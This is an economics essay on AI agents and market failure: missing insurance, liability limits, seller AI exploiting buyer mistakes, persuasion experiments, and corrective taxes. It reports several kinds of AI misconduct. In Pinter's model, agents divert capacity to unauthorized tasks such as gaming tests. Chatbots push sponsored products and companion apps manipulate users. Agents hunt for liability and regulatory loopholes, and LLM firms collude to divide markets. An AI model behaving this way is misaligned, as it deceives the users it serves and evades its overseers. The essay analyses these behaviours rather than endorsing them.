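Even a faithful agent can't buy its operator a claim that nobody sells. *Incomplete Markets*, a 1991 handbook chapter, treats complete markets as the ideal case and notes that real people are often unwilling or unable to make more than limited commitments about the future. Other claims are missing because nobody can verify the event they depend on, because a contract would cost more than it is worth, or because one of the parties doesn't exist yet.

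### Income lost to automation

Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year and has a one in five chance that AI will cut this to $30,000. An insurer that could spread the risk would charge her $4,000 for full cover, leaving her with $46,000 whatever happened. With the logarithmic utility used in the insurance examples, her uninsured income is worth the same to her as a certain $45,144. The missing policy therefore costs her about $860 a year.

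Somebody could afford to insure workers against losing income to automation, because automation usually makes other people richer. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent. If total income starts at 100, workers' income falls from 65 to 58 and owners' income rises from 35 to 47. Before anyone knew whether this would happen, owners could have promised workers part of the gain in return for a premium, and both might have been better off.

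But an insurer would struggle to tell whether the translator had lost her clients to AI or had stopped looking for work. Insurance would also give her less reason to retrain, a problem economists call moral hazard. Robert Shiller proposed avoiding this by basing payments on the average income in an occupation, which no single worker can change. Under his scheme, though, a translator who lost her clients while others prospered would receive nothing. She could instead buy shares in AI companies, but many of the people most at risk have little to invest, and competition might pass the gains from automation to customers instead of shareholders.

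### Harm to people not yet born

Suppose a company's waste will do 300 of damage in 80 years, and safer storage would cost 10 more today. At 3 per cent interest, that 10 grows to about 106 by then. The people living near the site in 80 years could repay the full cost with interest and still be 194 better off, but they can't agree to a loan today. The company's faithful agent will choose the cheaper storage unless a rule forbids it or the company's owners care about those people.

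A government can approximate this trade by borrowing to pay for the storage and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt. But those taxpayers have no say, and the government can just as easily borrow for things that don't benefit them.

Pareto efficiency is also a poor test over such long periods, because it compares how the same people fare under two outcomes. A large enough decision changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Derek Parfit pointed out that those children can't easily say the decision made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed.

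### Harm larger than a firm's assets

A firm with $10 billion in assets runs a project with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a court can't collect more than the firm owns, so the firm's expected liability is 0.1 per cent of $10 billion, or $10 million. If its owners care only about their own money, an agent that serves them faithfully will count only 1 per cent of the expected harm. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

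Suppose that spending $x$ million dollars on safety reduces the chance of the accident to $0.001e^{-x/100}$. The cost to society, in millions, is

$$x + 1{,}000\,e^{-x/100},$$

which is lowest when the firm spends about $230 million. The total cost is then $330 million, including the remaining expected harm. The firm's own cost is

$$x + 10\,e^{-x/100},$$

which rises from the first dollar, so its agent spends nothing. Society bears the full $1 billion, and the deadweight loss is $670 million.

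Human owners have the same incentive, so this failure persists when agents serve them faithfully. Agents could make it worse by finding cheap ways to limit liability further. For example, if the agent moved the project into a subsidiary with $100 million in assets, expected liability would fall to $100,000, unless a court made the parent company pay.

Insurance for the full $1 trillion would correct the incentive. An insurer that could check the firm's precautions would charge about $1 billion without them and $100 million with them, so the firm would gain by spending the $230 million on precautions. But the firm wouldn't choose to buy this policy, because it would pay at least $100 million to avoid an expected liability of at most $10 million. A law would have to require the cover, and an insurer would have to be willing to sell it.

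### What insurers cover in 2026

Nobody sells cover on that scale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the *Journal* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. Those companies have more to lose than the firm in the example, and a policy can also reassure investors and regulators.

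Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

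Losses are harder to insure when they are likely to happen together, as well as when they are large. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim this year. Expected claims are $100 million. If the failures are independent, total claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the businesses use one model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. If keeping that much money available costs 5 per cent a year, premiums have to total about $600 million to cover both that cost and the expected claims, six times the expected claims alone.

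According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims after a widely used model fails. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen considers errors with clear causes and limited losses fairly manageable. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organizations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme events with little historical data.

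Insurance still covers many smaller losses. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that product liability policies may pay for accidents involving self-driving cars, and employment policies for discrimination by a hiring tool. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it.

Insurers are starting to exclude generative AI risks from general liability policies. A standard form available since January 2026 removes cover for injury, property damage and some other claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers may not use every exclusion they file, and AIG said it had no immediate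 plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

Dedicated AI insurance policies fill some of the gap, but Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most language models.

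Missing insurance leaves the firm in Shavell's problem too careless, but it can also make ordinary businesses too cautious. If one uninsured claim could ruin a clinic, it might reject a useful diagnostic tool. Allen (2026) expresses this concern in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce safety standards and review incidents. Sharing losses would give each company a reason to watch the others. But ten firms with $10 billion each could pledge at most $100 billion, a tenth of the trillion. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses beyond what companies can pay. A government can cover far larger losses than an insurer can, but a free guarantee would give firms no extra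 reason to prevent the harm.

### Why price changes matter when insurance is missing

A fall in wages normally transfers money from workers to employers, so economists don't count it as waste. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that this reasoning generally fails when markets are incomplete. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had stated a similar conclusion in the title of *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*.

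Suppose the price of some good, such as an hour of work, rises by $\Delta p$ in a particular event. Let $x_h$ be the amount household $h$ buys, with sales counted as negative, and let $\lambda_h$ be what the household would pay today for an extra dollar in that event. The total effect, in today's money, is

$$-\Delta p \sum_h \lambda_h x_h.$$

Every purchase is somebody else's sale, so the net purchases $x_h$ add up to zero. With complete markets, people trade claims on the event until they all value the extra dollar equally, so the expression is zero. If they can't trade those claims, the dollar may be worth more to sellers than to buyers, and then the gains and losses from the price change don't cancel.

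For example, a worker earns 50 today and an owner 60. An AI breakthrough next year has an even chance of happening and would leave the worker with 30 and the owner with 90. With logarithmic utility, the worker would pay $0.5 \times 50/30 = 0.83$ today for an extra dollar after a breakthrough, while the owner would pay only $0.5 \times 60/90 = 0.33$. Both would gain if the worker paid the owner 0.50 today in exchange for a wage one dollar higher after a breakthrough.

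If firms installed slightly less AI, wages would be higher. Each firm has installed capacity up to the point where the last unit just pays for itself, so giving up that unit would cost its owners almost nothing apart from the higher wages. But no single firm's capacity affects wages much, so a faithful agent takes the wage as given, as a human owner would. A small tax on AI capacity could make both workers and owners better off if the proceeds and other taxes were used to compensate the owners.

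Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that some tax or subsidy of this kind almost always exists, even if the government can't create the missing insurance. A subsidy for AI might help more than a tax if, for example, AI made food cheaper in years when buyers were desperate. The proof doesn't show that the gain is large, and the government needs a lot of information to make sure that nobody loses. If it can't tell which type each household is and can only tax goods and pay everyone the same lump sum, it generally needs more taxable goods than household types.

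### Pinter's model of AI capacity

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a related effect with agents that are not faithful. Each firm in his model owns a fixed amount of AI capacity $A$. Its agent diverts an amount $b$ to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test, and uses the rest for production. It chooses $b$ to maximize

$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b),$$

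where $\Pi$ is the firm's profit, $m$ is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after possible losses, and $f$ is the agent's reward from the unauthorized task. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

When the agents all divert more, the supply of useful AI shrinks, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, they divert less than they would if wages stayed the same.

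Common risk works against this restraint. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster becomes that destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' test scores intact. As that likelihood rises, useful work looks less rewarding, so the agents divert more. In one example, the same parameters allow three equilibria, with about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of capacity diverted, although small disturbances would move the economy away from the middle one.

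Owners decide how much capacity to install before the agents divide it up. They anticipate their own agent's behaviour but ignore three effects of everybody installing more. First, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. Second, a higher risk of disaster encourages still more diversion. Third, the disaster itself becomes more likely. Pinter calls the resulting gaps between private and social returns "wedges". In his model with a single industry, all three normally make firms invest too much. In one example, they install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best.

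| Version of the single-industry model | Price wedge | Incentive wedge | Direct risk wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents divert, and diversion raises the risk | Too much investment | Too much investment | Too much investment |
| Agents divert, but the risk is fixed | Too much investment | None | None |
| Owners hire workers before agents divide up capacity | None | Too much investment | Too much investment |
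| Agents divert nothing | None | None | None |

With two industries, firms can invest too little in one of them. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which makes useful work more attractive to the software firms' agents. In Pinter's main example, diversion then falls by more in software than it rises in devices. He varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways, and a small expansion of the device industry raised welfare in 25 of them. A tax on AI capacity can therefore do harm if it falls on an industry where firms invest too little.

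The last row of the table shows that with faithful agents, diversion is zero, all three wedges vanish, and private investment is efficient. This result depends on two other assumptions. First, households in the model share wages and profits and can trade claims on income with and without a disaster, so nobody is in the position of the uninsured worker. Second, diversion is the only cause of disasters. But a faithful agent for the firm with $10 billion diverts nothing and still accepts a danger that falls mostly on other people.

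Nobody has measured how much real agents divert in Pinter's sense. He asked four language models for plausible figures, and their central estimates implied little diversion and a single equilibrium. These figures are the models' guesses, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

### Could agents create the missing markets?

Some markets are missing only because contracts cost too much to write and check. Agents that cut this cost could make small insurance policies worth selling, such as one that covers a freelancer for a month without work. They could make the deal over the early-morning lorries worthwhile for the same reason.

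Cheap monitoring could help with moral hazard too. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that when insurers can't see how careful their customers are, a small subsidy for fire extinguishers or a small tax on alcohol can make everyone better off. Neither would help if insurers could base premiums on every purchase that affects how careful a customer is. Agents could supply this information, but many people would dislike sharing it, as the monitored drivers did.

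Other obstacles have little to do with the cost of contracts. Agents can share every record of a translator's work and still disagree about whether she would have kept her clients without AI. Accurate forecasts can also destroy insurance by revealing who will need it. Even with better contracts, a firm may not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe, and unborn people can't sign contracts.

Perrier also notes that cheaper enforcement and verification don't guarantee better outcomes. Opening a new market can even do harm when other markets are still missing. In 1975 Oliver Hart constructed an example in which adding a market made everyone worse off, because the new trades changed the prices people had relied on to share their other risks.

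## What happens when a seller's AI knows the buyer's mistakes?

A new market can also do harm when buyers misjudge what it sells. Suppose a shop could offer an extended warranty on a washing machine. The machine has a one in ten chance of needing a repair that costs 200, so the warranty is worth about 20 to someone who could easily afford the repair. Providing it costs the shop 30, including paperwork. But 2 per cent of customers think the chance of a breakdown is one in four, so the warranty looks worth 50 to them.

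Each sales pitch for the warranty costs the shop 1. At a price of 50, the shop makes 20 on each sale before that cost, but only one customer in 50 buys. Pitching to everyone earns an average of 0.40 a pitch, which is less than the pitch costs. Suppose the shop's AI learns from browsing and past purchases which customers are likely to overrate the warranty, and it is right half the time. If the shop pitches only to those customers, it earns an average of 10 a pitch before the cost of the pitch.

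Each warranty sale gives the shop 20 and costs the buyer 30, so it destroys 10 of value. Among a million customers, 20,000 overrate the warranty, and the AI could reach them all with 40,000 pitches. The shop would make 360,000 after paying 40,000 for the pitches, and the buyers would lose 600,000. The deadweight loss would rise from zero to 240,000.

If rival shops could find the same customers, competition would push the price down to about 32, the cost of a warranty and two pitches. Buyers would then lose 12 instead of 30, but the waste would be the same.

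The sale is not a market failure by the first welfare theorem's standard, because each buyer preferred the warranty to the money. We see a loss only if we judge the purchase by what the buyer would want if she knew how often the machine breaks down.

### Hidden charges and the curse of debiasing

A rival could try to win customers by warning them about their mistakes. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this may not work. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and other extras, which cost Hilton nothing. They don't think about the extras when they book, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80.

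A competitor called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns travellers about Hilton's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can book at Hilton anyway, use her own phone and take taxis instead of renting a car. If this inconvenience is as bad for her as losing $10, her stay effectively costs $90, which is still less than Transparent charges. Transparent's warning therefore teaches Hilton's guests to avoid the extra charges but doesn't win any of them as customers, an effect Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

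In their general model, a share $\alpha$ of customers overlook the extras. The most a hotel can charge for the extras is $\bar{p}$, and avoiding them costs an attentive guest $e$. A hotel that charges $\bar{p}$ sells extras only to inattentive guests and earns $\alpha\bar{p}$ per guest. If it charges $e$, everyone buys them and it earns $e$. High hidden prices can therefore survive when

$$\alpha > \frac{e}{\bar{p}},$$

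which in the example means when more than half the guests are inattentive.

Suppose four-fifths of guests are inattentive, so $\alpha = 0.8$. Competition then sets the room price at $84. Inattentive guests pay $104 in total because they also buy the extras. Attentive guests pay $84 and go to $10 worth of trouble, $e$, to avoid the extras, which leaves them $94 worse off. That trouble is a deadweight loss because the extras cost nothing to supply. Averaged over all guests, the loss is $(1-\alpha)e$, or $2.

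Shopping agents that read the small print could at first increase this loss. If they cut the inattentive share to 60 per cent, twice as many guests avoid the extras and the loss doubles to $4. Once the inattentive share falls below half, hotels do better by charging $10 for the extras. Everyone then buys them, and the loss disappears.

Better data for sellers could also remove the loss. Hilton normally can't tell attentive guests from inattentive ones. If all hotels could, competition would make each kind of guest pay $100 in total, and no guest would have a reason to avoid the extras. Inattentive guests would save $4, and attentive guests would pay $6 more because they would lose their subsidy. An attentive guest's agent would then try to make its user look inattentive to get the subsidy back.

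Customers eventually learn about hidden charges, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay less in bank fees the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, and firms invent new fees, which a seller's AI could probably also help them do.

### Products that look better than they are

Everyone who stays at Hilton faces the same parking charge, but an online platform can learn which products a particular user will overrate. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) call such products glossy in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*. They say a product can be glossy because, for example, it looks attractive or its costs arrive late.

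In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses. Each product is either good or bad, and the user finds out by using it. A good product never disappoints, while an ordinary bad one soon does. A glossy product is also bad, but the user doesn't notice until the gloss wears off. Neither side knows which products are glossy before AI, but with AI the platform does, because it has watched similar people use them. The user's only mistake is not realizing that the platform knows, so she infers nothing about a product from the platform's choice to offer it.

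Suppose half of all products are good and 40 per cent of the bad ones are glossy. If the platform rules out the glossy ones, the chance that a remaining product is good rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, so the platform's knowledge could help the user. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it does help when the gloss wears off quickly, because a bad product then soon loses its appeal and the platform earns little by promoting it.

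If gloss lasts a long time, the platform earns more from glossy products. Nothing seems to go wrong, so the user grows more confident and will pay more. She ends up worse off than before AI, while the platform's profits rise. A larger product range makes this worse. In the example, each product has a one in five chance of being glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 36 per cent with two products and 89 per cent with ten.

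The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), has the same three results, which depend on users never becoming suspicious. A user who understood the platform's advantage would be warier of its recommendations, and her own agent could be wary on her behalf. The model also doesn't show how many real products seem better than they are for long.

### Prices that follow a mistake

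A seller's AI can exploit mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. As Bar-Gill (2019) explains in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, a seller that sets personal prices needs to know only what each person will pay, which depends on both their preferences and their mistakes. Two people might get the same benefit from a gym, but one knows she will go once a month while the other wrongly expects to go every week. An AI that maximizes revenue will charge the second person more.

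Buyers' mistakes can turn the efficiency gain from personal prices into a loss. Suppose, as before, that a product costs 20 to make and the Qth unit is worth $100 - Q$ to its buyer, but now every buyer overestimates the product's value by the same amount. The table compares a monopolist that charges a single price with one that charges each buyer the most they will pay.

| Overestimate | Loss with a single price | Loss with personal prices | Buyers' gain with a single price | Buyers' gain with personal prices |
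|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 20 | 450 | 200 | 250 | −2,000 |
| 40 | 200 | 800 | −600 | −4,800 |

With a single price, these mistakes make the market more efficient. The monopolist's high price keeps away some people who should buy, and overestimating the product brings some of them back. With personal prices, everyone who should buy already does, so mistakes only add buyers for whom the product is worth less than it costs to produce. In this example, personal prices increase the deadweight loss once the overestimate exceeds about 27, and they make buyers worse off whatever the size of the overestimate.

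Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common than underestimates because sellers encourage them. But he notes that a false belief that helps one seller may hurt its competitors, and that people with limited budgets can't overspend on everything.

### Can AI persuade people to buy?

Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, their choices and how they use small sums of money, but they provide much less evidence on whether people end up buying things they shouldn't.

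*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the one involving money, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

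The other experiments measured political attitudes. On a 100-point scale, AI changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

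Donating less than £1 from a bonus is very different from making a large purchase. The experiment also doesn't show that the donors made a mistake, since they may have been glad to give. The researchers found no lasting effect when they offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later. That may matter less for sales than for elections, because a seller needs the customer to agree only once.

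In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary shopping. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to promote as sponsored. They also scored how well participants identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias.

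| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

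Talking to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told it to sell. The warning and labels may have had no effect on choices, since the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent wasn't statistically significant. The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books and added caveats about the others or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. Conversations with more of this faint praise for the other books were more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored one.

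After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the chatbots created genuine conviction. That may be right, but the people who overrate the warranty are convinced too, and the participants hadn't read their books yet. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

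We probably can't learn much about waste from the study. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, these were about as good as the others on average, and steering someone from one book to an equally good one wastes almost nothing. A real seller would promote the books with the highest profit margins. Participants also spent none of their own money.

### Evidence from real customers

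Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied people spending their own money, through experiments at a large cross-border online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent. AI-written marketing messages and titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect on sales.

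The customers without the chatbot had no live help at all before buying, so the chatbot may simply have told people what they needed to know. Returns didn't rise and ratings didn't fall, which is some evidence against widespread regret. But customers rarely return something if they never discover that they overpaid, and the washing-machine owner may never learn the breakdown rate. AI had larger effects on less experienced customers, who may have needed more information or been easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations. (Two of the researchers advised the retailer during the project, and another worked there.)

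Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers may be harder to recognize than those on a search page. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants often failed to notice personalized advertisements in the answers. They sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertisements, though preferring an answer doesn't mean they would buy the product.

Some chatbots make money from their users' time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. GPT-4o posed as a user, chatted briefly and said goodbye. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something interesting to come.

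In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase seemed to come from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. If ten extra minutes earn an app 0.10 from advertising but take up time the user values at 2, and she doesn't enjoy them, the net loss is 1.90. De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement, not purchases, so their results don't show whether people also spent more.

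They did find that the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticize it to others. An agent that faithfully served the company would weigh these losses, so it might avoid clumsy guilt trips and keep the tactics that users don't resent.

### Would a buyer's agent help?

A simple instruction can sometimes protect a user from a biased recommendation. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company running the chatbot gently encouraged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) extended that study by adding short instructions from the user. The most effective instruction cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But the study did not measure what people bought, and a company with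 more to gain might encourage its chatbot more strongly.

An agent that works only for the buyer could still repeat her mistakes, even though it wouldn't favour sponsors. Suppose she pays 60 a month for a gym that she visits once a month, although a single visit costs 15. An agent that predicts her choices from past purchases will renew the membership. An agent that learns from her satisfaction does no better with the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because she stays satisfied until the gloss wears off. It could do better by learning from the experience of many other users, as the platform does.

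The agent has to recognize a mistake before it can correct it, and a purchase alone isn't enough evidence of one. One buyer may pay 50 for the warranty because she thinks the machine breaks down more often than it does. Another may know the breakdown rate but have no savings, so an unexpected bill of 200 would leave her unable to pay her rent. The agent should correct the first buyer's belief, but the second may be making a good decision.

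Refusing every such warranty would be a crude solution. Suppose the warranty is really worth only 20 to half of the agent's users who want one, and 60 to the other half. If the agent refuses to pay 50 for any of them, it saves each mistaken user 30 and costs each of the others 10, so the users gain 10 on average. But each sale to a mistaken user would have reduced total surplus by 10, while each of the other sales would have added 30, so refusing them all reduces total surplus by an average of 10.

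The user's agent would do better to tell her that one machine in ten breaks down and ask whether she still wants the warranty. Mistaken users would decline and the others would buy. But asking takes the user's attention, and an agent that questions every purchase is much less useful.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

An agent that overrides its user's choices can be accused of paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people may not have a consistent set of true preferences beneath their mistakes for an adviser to discover. A company that supplied agents to millions of people could also impose its own view of a good life on all of them, or present what was good for the company as good for its users.

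This objection applies much less to correcting facts. Telling someone how often a washing machine breaks down requires no opinion about how she should live, and she can still buy the warranty. In 2003 Colin Camerer and colleagues defended what they called asymmetric paternalism, meaning measures that greatly help people who are making mistakes and do little harm to everyone else. The question about the breakdown rate fits this description if the agent doesn't ask such questions too often.

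Conflicts within one person are harder. Suppose a gambler tells his agent at noon to block any bets after midnight, then orders it after midnight to place one. Either way, the agent obeys its operator. Refusing the bet isn't paternalistic in the usual sense, since the gambler asked for the block, but he may have changed his mind for a good reason. The agent could require a day's notice to remove the block, which would protect him from an impulse without binding him forever. He would still have to choose that rule, and the supplier would have to set a default in case he didn't.

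Defenders of correction can also reply that a choice isn't free from influence just because nobody corrects it. If a seller's AI spent ten minutes creating a desire for a book, the purchase is weak evidence that the book was good for the buyer. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues more generally that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. Ruan proposes judging economic activity by whether it gives people a lasting ability to flourish, which includes their health, relationships and control over their own lives. The argument is conceptual, and somebody would still have to decide how much each of these matters.

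What a faithful agent should do depends on which standard defines its operator's goals. If his goals are whatever he chooses at each moment, the agent should buy the warranty. If they are what he would choose after learning the facts and thinking about them, it should first tell him the breakdown rate. The second standard protects him better from mistakes but gives the agent more room to substitute its judgement for his.

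### What consumer law forbids

Consumer law deals more easily with false statements and obstructive designs than with a seller that exploits a mistake it didn't cause. American federal law prohibits deceptive practices and unfair ones, defined as those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The shop in the warranty example tells no lies, and it could argue that customers were free to look up the breakdown rate.

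The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against designs that trap customers. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's accusations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required hotels and sellers of live-event tickets to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. But the rule doesn't require them to include charges for optional extras, like those at Gabaix and Laibson's hotel.

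European Union law prohibits unfair practices likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, the test is the effect on the average member of that group. The difference matters for the warranty because 98 per cent of the shop's customers would never buy it. The European Commission's 2021 guidance, which doesn't bind courts, suggests that when a practice is highly personalized, a court could even consider its effect on the single person it targeted.

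Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Losing 30 on a warranty probably wouldn't count as significant harm, but being drawn further into debt by an AI that seeks out gambling addicts might.

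Many other rules rely on disclosure, which did little to change people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Bar-Gill suggests requiring sellers to tell each customer how much they are likely to benefit from a product. A gym might have to tell a customer, for example, that people with similar habits usually come once a month. This addresses the customer's mistake more directly than a "Sponsored" label does, but the gym would make the prediction and would have a reason to make it optimistic.

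## Should the fix go into the rules, the operator or the AI?

A government that wants honest forecasts from the gym could change the market's rules, for example by making every gym publish how often its members come. It could hold the operator responsible by letting members sue a gym whose forecasts are too high. Or it could regulate the AI itself and require every sales agent to forecast honestly, even if the gym wants otherwise. Governments have the same choice with most of the other market failures.

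### A tax that faithful agents act on

In the earlier externality example, where each unit did 20 of harm to outsiders, faithful agents traded 40 units instead of the efficient 30. If producers have to pay a tax of 20 on each unit, trade stops where the price buyers would pay equals the cost of production plus the tax:

$$100 - Q = 20 + Q + 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = 30.$$

The agents don't have to know about the harm or care about it. They respond because their operators pay the tax.

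A cap of 30 units would work equally well at first. But if AI then cut production costs by 20, the efficient output would rise to 40. The tax would still lead agents to produce that amount, while the cap would hold output at 30 and lose 100 of surplus, the same loss as with no rule at all. The government would have to adjust the tax only if the harm per unit changed.

Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes for activities that are worth doing in moderation, such as some tracking of individuals, and bans for uses of AI that society considers too harmful to allow. They add that letting victims charge a fee is equivalent to taxing the harm and giving the victims the revenue, but this is true only if the fee equals the harm. In the clean-air example, the family's agent charged lorries 30 for a harm of 10.

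### Agents that search for gaps

A tax also has to fall on the harm itself. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott objects to taxing a factory's product when the harm comes from its smoke. Suppose a filter costs 5 per unit of the product and removes three-quarters of the harm. If the tax is 20 on each unit, no producer's agent will buy the filter, because it doesn't reduce the tax. If the tax falls on the harm, the producer pays 5 for the filter and 5 in tax on each unit. Output is then 35, and net surplus is 1,225, compared with 900 under the product tax.

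An agent that looks for filters will also look for loopholes. Suppose the city charges lorries 50 to use the residential street before seven. The route saved the delivery company only 30, so its agent gives it up. But the agent finds a parallel street that the rule doesn't mention, which saves 25 and wakes just as many people. Society's net loss rises from 20 to 25 each morning. A human dispatcher might have found the same street, but an agent can check every street against every by-law in minutes, so even small gaps become worth using. A regulator's own agents could look for such gaps before the rule takes effect.

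*Institutional AI* reports an experiment with automatic enforcement. Pairs of language models ran two firms that could each make two products. Lin and colleagues had earlier seen firms in this market divide the products between them. A program tracked how far each firm specialized and how much of each product it supplied. It could warn a firm, fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, or suspend it from the market. Firms that went back to competing earned credits against later fines.

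In 90 runs under each set of rules, severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of runs without enforcement and 5.6 per cent with it. But the program decided whom to fine using specialization and market shares, which were also the study's main measures, so the agents could have improved their scores without lowering prices. Real regulators also rarely see every firm's output as soon as it changes.

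### Holding operators responsible

Liability works like a tax that the operator pays after the harm occurs. If outsiders can recover the full 20 for each unit, faithful agents again stop at 30. But if outsiders win only one case in four, the expected payment is 5 per unit, so output is 37.5 and the deadweight loss is about 56. Courts could award four times the harm to compensate, but agents would then have more reason to make the harm hard to trace.

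*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests liability in a market that resembles car repair. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a large or a small problem, and only the sellers can tell which. A treatment that costs 6 solves either kind, while one that costs 2 solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer.

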